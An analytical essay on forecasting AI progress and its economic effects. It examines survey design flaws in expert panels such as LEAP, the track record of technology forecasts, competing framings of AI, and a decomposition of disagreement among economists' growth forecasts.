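Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for the automation of all occupations than for the automation of all tasks. One possible reason is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that those asked about occupations had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about that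 job may have made full automation seem more remote. Because the questions differed in several ways at once, the survey can't separate these explanations.

The survey also randomly assigned researchers to one of two question formats. Half gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone. The other half gave the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for the question about tasks. The half that named years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while the half that named probabilities put it 34 years away. Because the assignment was random and each format had more than 800 usable answers, the format almost certainly caused the difference.

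The method of combining answers also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. If a third of respondents give an event no chance this century, the average reaches 50% only when the other two-thirds average 75%. A minority of firm sceptics can therefore make the combined date much later.

Asking the same question repeatedly can show how opinion changes. Researchers became more optimistic about progress between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, moving their date for tasks from 2060 to 2047 and their date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. Comparing the 2022 answer about tasks with the 2023 answer about occupations would wrongly suggest that they had become far more pessimistic.

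### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. It plans to score the answers as outcomes become known, which few earlier surveys of experts did.

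In one of the first questions, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say in 2030 that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues wrote in the first version of their report that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario, but the experts had predicted the share of panellists who would choose it.

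The two numbers can be far apart. Let *p* be the chance an expert gives to rapid progress. Let *h* be the share of panellists the expert thinks will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and *l* the share who will choose it even if progress is slower. The expected share of votes is then

*ph + (1 − p)l*

The table shows four experts who would all answer 23%.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, *h* | Share choosing it if progress is slower, *l* | Expert's actual probability of rapid progress, *p* |
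|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

If an expert expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, the share they give equals the probability they assign to the outcome. Otherwise, their answer reflects their beliefs about both AI and the panel.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compares the survey question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who puts the odds of an eruption at 40% might answer 0%, because the volcano is more likely not to erupt, or might answer 40%, the average over both outcomes. The Institute's scoring rule penalises the squared error, so it rewards the average, but few people would work that out during a long survey.

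In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), the blogger titotal argues that many respondents probably answered the wrong question. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question. If many respondents did the same, even the formula above can't recover what the experts believed.

The Institute changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking experts to predict a vote because votes can be counted, while people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. Its researchers also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on several other questions, and titotal accepts this. But titotal proposes asking experts directly for their own probability first, and then asking them to predict the panel's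 vote. That seems better, because the Institute would learn what experts believe and could still score their predictions.

Bouchard also objected that no scenario was slower than the one labelled "slow". In that scenario, AI handles about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by 2030 well below 1 in 1,000, but one of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The software part looks much less demanding now that METR puts public models' 50% time horizon at up to 27 hours. Still, calling a scenario "slow" may influence what respondents consider normal. The Institute could measure that effect by giving a random half of the panel different scenarios, much as Grace and colleagues varied their format.

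### How large do experts expect AI's effects to be?

LEAP panellists also forecast the scale of AI's impact using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040. The table gives their average answers from spring 2026, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

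| Level | Description | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above, which roughly matches Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. The superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

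The direction of the change is clearer than its size. A mean of 8 could come from a group that unanimously expects an impact like electricity's, or from one split between those who expect an impact like the credit card's and those who expect one like agriculture's. A step from 7 to 8 also may not be the same size as a step from 8 to 9. Individual forecasts changed more than the average did. Fifteen per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

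The scale also doesn't specify how to decide in 2040 which level AI has reached. Electricity's rating of 8 reflects a century of use, but seventeen years after the first public power stations opened, hardly any American homes had electric light. A panellist who expects AI to matter as much as electricity eventually, but to spread as slowly, should choose a level below 8 for 2040.

### How accurate were earlier technology forecasts?

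Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of 100 innovations expected by 2000 is one of the few old collections of forecasts large enough to grade. Open Philanthropy describes how Richard Albright graded it by having eight judges with scientific and technical backgrounds independently rate each forecast on a five-point scale. Kahn and Wiener had called all 100 innovations very likely. If that means a 90% chance, about 90 should have arrived by 2000, but fewer than half did. The forecasters were therefore badly overconfident, though much less so about computing.

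Albright's top two grades were both for predictions that had come true, with the highest reserved for "truly remarkable" ones and the second for good ones. The scale therefore combines accuracy with how impressive the forecast was. Vague wording also makes grading harder. If a forecaster predicts more mechanised housekeeping, a judge could accept dishwashers as success or require a robot that cleans the house.

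Forecasters tend to grade their own predictions generously. Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade predictions for the same year from one of Kurzweil's books, they judged only about half to be correct.

A hit rate is also hard to interpret unless we know how difficult the forecasts were. Someone who predicts that computers will get faster every year will have a high hit rate without providing any new information. A fairer test is whether the forecaster did better than a simple rule, such as extending the recent trend.

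*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, a 2013 paper by Shannon Fye and colleagues, examined a few hundred past forecasts. Forecasts that used quantitative methods were more accurate about when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen. Forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for the distant future, and errors were about as likely to be too early as too late. Like Albright, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most. In 2018 Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar pattern in military technology forecasts from the 1990s, which were more accurate about information systems than about weapons and other physical equipment.

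The success of computing forecasts may encourage people who forecast AI, but much of it probably came from Moore's law, which gave forecasters a steady trend to follow. Early predictions about machine intelligence were less accurate. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

### Recent forecasts of AI

More recent errors have mostly been underestimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast risks to humanity, and 38 of their nearer-term questions had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both expected too little progress in AI. Language models scored much higher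 than they had predicted on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters underestimated progress the most, despite their records of accurate forecasting.

LEAP's panel made a similar error in spring 2026. The Institute asked respondents to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

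The panel's median forecast had the time horizon growing from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months. That is close to what extending METR's long-run trend since 2019 would have given, but horizons had recently been doubling in about four months. The median was only 10% above the May result, with almost eight months left, so it will prove too low unless progress at the forecast's success rate nearly stopped. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% success, so it doesn't show whether the median was too low.

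The panel's longer forecasts imply an even sharper slowdown. The median expert expected a model to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If horizons reached only 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and then doubled every seven months, a model would pass eight hours in September 2027.

### The Millennium Prize question

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of them or substantially help solve one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the median expert's estimates as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave no more than 10%.

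On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI had some groups of AI agents try to prove that the equations are well behaved and others try to disprove it, and the agents found a disproof. The result came about a year after the panel was surveyed, far sooner than most of its members expected. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey were further off, expecting AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem about twenty years after it could write a bestselling novel, so in the 2040s at the earliest.

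Yet LEAP's question is still open, because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, this requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. The answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be no, but the answer for 2030 will be yes if the Clay Institute moves promptly. The institute took more than seven years to recognize Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only earlier success.

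The Brier score shows how much this rule matters. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so a lower score is better. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030.

| Outcome | Median expert's score | Mayland's score |
|---|---|---|
| No by 2027 | 0.10² = 0.01 | 0.02² = 0.0004 |
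| Yes by 2030 | (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64 | (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36 |
| No by 2030 | 0.20² = 0.04 | 0.40² = 0.16 |

Mayland will score better than the panel for 2027 because he read the rules. Which of them scores better for 2030 now depends largely on how quickly the prize committee acts. A forecaster interested in AI's ability should instead grade the panel on when the proof appeared, and by that standard its probabilities were too low. An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this miss alone is little evidence of a bias, but it is stronger evidence alongside the benchmark forecasts, which erred in the same direction.

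The experts' reasons are also informative. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was 12 to 18 months from solving one of the problems. Sceptics discounted this as a corporate claim. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. A rival company produced a solution 20 months after Hassabis spoke. His commercial interest was a reason for caution, but he knew about work that outsiders couldn't see.

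### Do these errors carry over to the economy?

Since experts underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, it is tempting to raise all their other forecasts too. The evidence for doing so is thinner than the number of resolved questions suggests. If language models improve faster than expected, they will beat the forecasts on every benchmark at once. When *n* errors all have correlation *ρ* with each other, they carry about as much information about the average error as

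*n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent errors. With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.8, that is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. Ten surprises of this kind are worth little more than one.

Forecasting questions that resolve quickly are an unrepresentative sample, because benchmark scores arrive within days of a new model while national productivity figures take years. Forecasters can be wrong in different directions on different measures. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a review of predictions for 2025 found that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

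Forecasting skill may not carry over from one kind of question to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that nobody knows how far this extends to unusual ones. AI systems did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

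Questions about adoption are a better guide to economic effect, and some will resolve fairly soon. One LEAP question asks what share of American ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles will provide. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which amounts to doubling every year. The median expert predicted 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030, which amounts to tripling every year until 2027 and then growing by about 40% a year. Mayland suspects that experts expect physical deployment to follow software too quickly, and the 2027 result will test this.

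The experts' forecast for AI use at work looks cautious. Their median forecast was that people would use generative AI in 18% of American working hours by 2030. The share was 5.7% in August 2025, so the forecast implies growth of about 25% a year, compared with recent growth of about 55%. If the faster rate continued, the share would reach 18% in spring 2028. But that rate comes from only two surveys, and adoption usually slows eventually. It would be reasonable to raise this forecast somewhat. Raising forecasts of productivity or employment by the same proportion would require evidence that the extra hours of use produce extra output, which benchmark results don't provide.

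### Checklist for reading a published forecast

1. Find the exact question in the full report, because summaries lose detail. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complains that a blog post about LEAP left out the nuance in the full report. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters and so has a stake in how people describe them, but readers can check the complaint against the report.
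2. Identify whether the forecast is about capability, use or economic effect, and use it only for decisions that depend on that measure.
3. Look for conditions. LEAP's median expert in spring 2026 expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, but only on the assumption that it arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.
4. See what respondents read before answering. For the question about working hours, the Institute showed them a current figure of 2%, from an early draft of a study whose later version implied about 4%. Someone who expected use to grow ninefold would have answered 18% from the first figure and about 37% from the second.
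5. Check who replied. Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and people working in industry were less likely to respond than academics. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to do every task about 11 years sooner than the others did.
6. Look at the spread as well as the median. Across LEAP's early questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.
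7. Read the rule for deciding the outcome, including any waiting period, and work out whether the event could happen years before the forecast resolves.
8. Note when respondents answered. The 2047 date appeared in a journal in October 2025, two years after the survey.
9. Calculate the growth rate the forecast implies and compare it with the recent rate. If the two differ widely, look for the forecaster's reason.
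10. Look for the forecasters' record on similar questions over a similar period. A good record on next year's elections is weak evidence about the economy of 2045.

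## Comparing the framings and combining them

A framing is a general account of what kind of thing a technology is, and it implies answers about the technology's stage, scale and speed. Two people can read the same AI benchmark results and disagree about almost everything that follows if one sees AI as the successor to the smartphone and the other sees it as the successor to farming. Four framings dominate the debate. Supporters describe AI as another computing platform, as a general-purpose technology that will spread slowly, or as a change on the scale of agriculture or industry. Many people also call it an investment boom, which could be true whichever of the other framings is right.

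### Another computing platform

The technology analyst Benedict Evans places AI in a series of platform shifts that have come every ten to fifteen years, from mainframes to personal computers, the web and smartphones. Each time, developers and investors moved to the new platform and many early leaders failed. The old platforms stayed in use but drew less attention, and banks still run mainframes today. On this view, AI will create some enormous companies and ruin others, and people will eventually think of it as ordinary software.

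*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) finds the same pattern in who benefits. Personal computers, the internet and mobile phones each gave ordinary people abilities that only large organisations had had, while a few companies dominated production, and AI seems to be repeating this.

Evans also notes that when the iPhone appeared in 2007, nobody knew what people would do with it, but engineers knew roughly how fast its chips, screen and battery could improve. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how good their models can get. The history of platforms is therefore a better guide to how companies will compete over AI than to how much AI will eventually do.

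### A general-purpose technology that spreads slowly

The best-known version of this framing is Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that benefits and harms come from deploying AI, not from developing it, and that a long chain of causes separates the two. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan says AI may matter as much as electricity, but over decades instead of months or years.

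The main evidence is the long delay between the introduction of electric motors and the productivity gains they brought. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that AI is entering an economy that earlier technologies have already streamlined, so the tasks it speeds up are often not the bottlenecks. Competition can also use up the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents ten times faster, each may file ten times as many, and the case will take just as long.

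The guide also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 forecast what AI would be like in 2026. He was strikingly accurate about the technology and, as he has conceded, mostly wrong about its social effects. This is only one forecaster's record, but it suggests that knowing what AI will be able to do is not enough to predict what society will do with it.

The historian Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, argues that people are taking up generative AI in a thoroughly ordinary way. But the result could still be extraordinary because, as *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues, change can be slow and still be different in kind. If a technology took fifty years to replace nearly all human labour, it would have spread no faster than electricity did, but its effect would be unprecedented.

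### A change like farming or industry

Supporters of the transformative view point out that economic growth has changed pace before. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that world output doubled about every 900 years when most people farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Another such change would look impossible to anyone extrapolating from the past century, just as industrial growth would have looked impossible in 1700. Supporters propose that AI could cause one by doing nearly all work, including research, so that a shortage of people would no longer limit growth.

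Fisher and Severini trace much of this thinking to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1993 Vinge named three forces that would push technology beyond human control: steady acceleration, machines that design better machines, and competition so intense that nobody would dare stop. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, relies on the second and third. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and far surpass people within months, while the United States and China race each other.

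Sceptics reply that all growth eventually follows an S-curve. Ray Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology but argues that a new one takes over as the old one flattens, so the total keeps accelerating. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Modis's own forecasts have also had problems. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, but use in the United States has passed 90%.

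Two past accelerations are too few to establish a pattern, and there is also evidence of a slowdown. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study which found that research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the world had to double its research effort in that time to keep progress steady. AI might supply that effort many times over, but whether it will is the point in dispute.

### An investment boom

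In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez divided the past 250 years into five revolutions of roughly half a century each. The first began with mechanised cotton mills in 1771 and the most recent with the microprocessor in 1971. In the first half of each revolution, investors pour money into the new technology until prices no longer reflect profits and the market crashes. In the second half, established businesses use the infrastructure, and the gains spread more widely.

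British railways fit this description well. Spending on them reached nearly 7% of national income in 1847, and shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, but the tracks went on to carry the country's trade. American telecoms companies repeated the pattern in the late 1990s. Many laid optical fibre on the assumption that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was only about doubling each year. Most of the fibre lay unused after the crash of 2000, and several of the companies went bankrupt, but traffic kept growing and the cheap capacity later helped video streaming to spread.

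Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $448 billion in 2025. That is about 1.5% of American GDP, though not all of it went on AI or was spent in the United States. The railways absorbed a much larger share of the economy, but AI chips go out of date in a few years, whereas rails and fibre last for decades. A crash would therefore leave less useful infrastructure behind, apart from buildings and power connections.

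Perez regards AI as part of the computing revolution that began in 1971, which would put the main crash in the past. Others use her cycle to predict a crash in AI. Evidently, one can't use the cycle to tell where a technology stands without first deciding when its revolution began.

### Does the hype cycle hold up?

The consultancy Gartner introduced a simpler model, the hype cycle, in 1995. In this model, expectations of a new technology rise quickly to a peak, drop into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb gradually to a plateau, where the technology is in productive use. Gartner offers clients its charts as a way to tell hype from commercial promise and time their investments.

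Researchers have had mixed results when testing the hype cycle. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that hardly anyone had confirmed the cycle experimentally, although it was very popular with companies. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study of 151 technologies, most of which followed the general pattern. But *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out.

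These results depend heavily on which technologies a study includes and how it measures expectations. Many technologies appeared on Gartner's own charts in only one year, so the charts are weak evidence for a steady progression. According to reviews cited in *Sora is Incredible and Scary* (2024), a technology may go through several peaks and troughs, or no cycle at all. AI has had at least two earlier booms, which ended in funding cuts in the 1970s and late 1980s.

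The blogger Gerard complains that people whose technologies have failed use the hype cycle to argue that success must follow. But by *The Economist*'s figures, a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovering. The cycle also can't predict when a technology will recover, because it describes expectations, while the S-curve of diffusion describes use. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) notes that researchers have barely worked out how the two curves affect each other.

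### What the framings imply

| Framing | Stage of AI | Scale | Speed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing platform | A few years into a new platform | Comparable to the internet or smartphones | 10–15 years to become standard | AI does most office work with little supervision, or growth stays far above that of the computer boom |
| Slow general-purpose technology | Capability well advanced, reorganisation hardly begun | Comparable to electricity | Decades | Hospitals, courts and factories reorganise around AI within two or three years of its being able to do the work |
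| Change like farming or industry | Close to a threshold in capability | Growth several times faster than today's | Years, or a decade or two, after the threshold | AI can do nearly all work for ten years, and growth stays at 2–3% |
| Investment boom | Near a financial peak | No implication | A crash within a few years, then slower deployment | Revenue catches up with investment and no crash occurs |

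Platforms and slow general-purpose technologies are hard to tell apart by scale, since computers are a general-purpose technology. They differ more in speed and in which companies benefit. The investment boom has no entry for scale because the internet went on to reach billions of people even after the crash of 2000.

### Can the framings be tested?

Mounk suggested to Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity seems rather abnormal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* makes a similar complaint, because Narayanan has described future AI systems to which chief executives could delegate most of their big decisions. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell welcomes the label but expects people to misinterpret it.

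These complaints about a word reflect a more serious objection, that the thesis rules out too little to be tested. It is compatible with both rapid progress in AI and no progress at all. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that they should not have gained supporters because GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, and should not lose any if a breakthrough came the next day.

They largely accept the criticism. The guide calls the thesis a very weak claim that many readers find "almost tautological", but worth stating because it contradicts the view that superintelligence is coming soon, which seems just as obvious to those who hold it. They also decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in detail because they think the outcome depends on choices people haven't made yet.

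This explains why they bothered to state the thesis, but it doesn't make the thesis testable. Their specific predictions are easier to test. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, and they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks shaky, because AI forecasters already match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. An essay listed by Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, argued in August 2026 that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. That is the most important claim to watch, because they concede that self-improving AI could prove them wrong.

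The transformative view is also hard to test when it doesn't include a date. If growth is ordinary this year, its supporters can say that AI hasn't reached the threshold, and if a predicted year passes without the expected change, they can name a later one. In 1983 Vinge wrote that the route to superhuman intelligence could not yet be predicted and was not important. Ten years later he said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is easier to check. *AI 2027* is easier still to check because it describes events almost month by month.

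A short calculation shows how much a date helps. Suppose the slow-diffusion view gave a 90% chance that American growth would stay below 3% in 2028, and it does. Someone who expects the AI threshold in the 2030s might have given that outcome 80%, so an observer who began with even odds between the two views would move only to 53% in favour of slow diffusion. Someone who expected the threshold in early 2027 might have given it 30%, and the observer would then move to 75%. These probabilities are illustrative, but the advocates of each framing could supply their own.

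Makrehchi suggests five tests for whether AI is following the usual course of technology or breaking away from it:

1. Can simple trends still predict how well models perform?
2. Are AI systems improving their own training without human oversight?
3. Do audits and incident reports still reduce harm?
4. Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress?
5. Do jobs, schools and laws adapt within years, or does change overwhelm them within months?

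The first question is a poor test, because a predictable trend can lead to an unprecedented result. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would reach a full working year of about 2,000 hours in autumn 2028. Progress would count as normal under Makrehchi's test throughout that period. The last question is the most useful for separating slow diffusion from the transformative view, because it is about how fast society changes.

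### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini think technical evidence will not settle the argument. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and sceptics, each with a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil regard the transformation as inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, regard it as likely. Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but expect slower growth. Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such forecasts.

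On this account, all of them must take a position on three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how much history a forecast should draw on, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. Fisher and Severini argue that none of the answers can be scientifically proved. They place the heavier burden on the transformationalists, who need favourable answers to all three. They also warn that belief in the transformation can help bring it about, because governments and companies that think it inevitable will race to be first.

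The question about non-biological intelligence matters less for the economy than some framings suggest. A firm that replaces its accountants with software needs the accounts to be right, whether or not the software understands them. Deciding how much history to use is difficult. A forecaster who looks only at the past 150 years of American growth sees a steady rate, while one who goes back to the start of farming, roughly 10,000 years ago, sees a sharp acceleration. No one can prove in advance whether innovation will outpace its obstacles, but a forecaster only needs evidence that makes one answer more likely.

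### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Karger and colleagues offer a way to check where people disagree. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast the American economy first without assuming any scenario, then under each of three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all five-day freelance programming jobs. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory.

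The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, with the two kinds of AI specialist combined.

| Group | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid scenario, 2025–29 | Rapid scenario, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

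The combined expert forecast for the rapid scenario is growth of around 4% a year by 2050. That is a big change, similar to the growth of the 1950s and 1960s, but far below the 30% that some economic models allow. In their written reasons, the economists most often said that technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. In effect, most of them apply the slow-diffusion framing even to AI that can outperform people at nearly everything.

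The forecast levels warrant caution. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to them. And the ranges around the medians are wide. The typical economist put a 10% chance on growth of at least 7% in the late 2040s if AI advances rapidly.

### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

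In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham concluded that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean). They illustrated the method with two imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
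|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.0%, standard deviation 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.4%, standard deviation 0.6 |

The calculation runs as follows.

1. Combine the forecasts for each scenario. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. A contributes four-fifths of that probability, so combined growth in the rapid scenario is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. In the other scenario it is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%.
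2. Find the variance that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. This is 0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39.
3. Split that figure in two. A's own doubt about the scenario contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 5.36² = 6.90 and B's contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 5.36² = 2.59, for an average of 4.74. The remaining 0.65 arises because A and B give rapid progress different probabilities.
4. Add each forecaster's uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known, which is 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
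5. Add their disagreement about growth within a scenario. Their forecasts are 2 points apart if progress is rapid and 0.4 points apart otherwise. Weighted by probability, this comes to 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19.

The total is 6.05. The table compares each part's share with the results for real economists forecasting growth up to 2030. The calculation for the economists combined the slow and moderate scenarios into one.

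| Source of variance | A and B | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the chance of each scenario | 11% | 0.3% |

Among the economists, disagreement about AI's effects produced about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about its pace. The result was similar for the other groups and for employment and inequality. Disagreement about effects accounted for 40% of the variance among economists and 62% among AI specialists for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050.

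Economists disagree about the pace of AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 20%. Their disagreement adds little variance because they expect the scenario to make little difference to growth. The published shares imply that their combined growth forecast was only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. The method squares that gap, so if they had expected a ten-point difference, the same disagreement about pace would have added about a hundred times as much variance.

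This may also explain why Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion. He was comparing economists with people in the AI industry who expect enormous effects, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey may have missed the most extreme of these people. The arrival date matters a great deal to someone who expects explosive growth once AI can do all work.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also counts some disagreement about pace as disagreement about effects, but the distortion is probably small. The economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 0.6 points apart, so even large disagreements over which scenario was more likely would account for just one or two per cent of the variance. Karger and colleagues raise another problem, which is that two people may picture different abilities under the same scenario. Judging by their written reasons, though, most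 seem to have pictured something similar.

A later survey supports this. When the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its own panel in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the earlier survey. Yet the median overall growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both. The surveys questioned different groups of economists, so comparing them isn't a clean measure of how opinion changed.

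On this evidence, Fisher and Severini are partly right. Economists who imagine the same AI still disagree about its effects, and they defend their forecasts with historical comparisons more than with technical arguments. But nearly 80% of the variance is individual economists' stated uncertainty about growth within a scenario, so most of the spread would remain even if they all adopted the same view of history.

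### Combining the framings

Since the evidence doesn't single out one framing, an analyst can give each a weight. In this illustrative example, each weight is the probability that the framing is right, and the growth rates are annual averages for the American economy in the 2030s.

| Framing | Weight | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Computing platform | 0.3 | 2% |
| Slow general-purpose technology | 0.5 | 3% |
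| Change like farming or industry | 0.2 | 8% |

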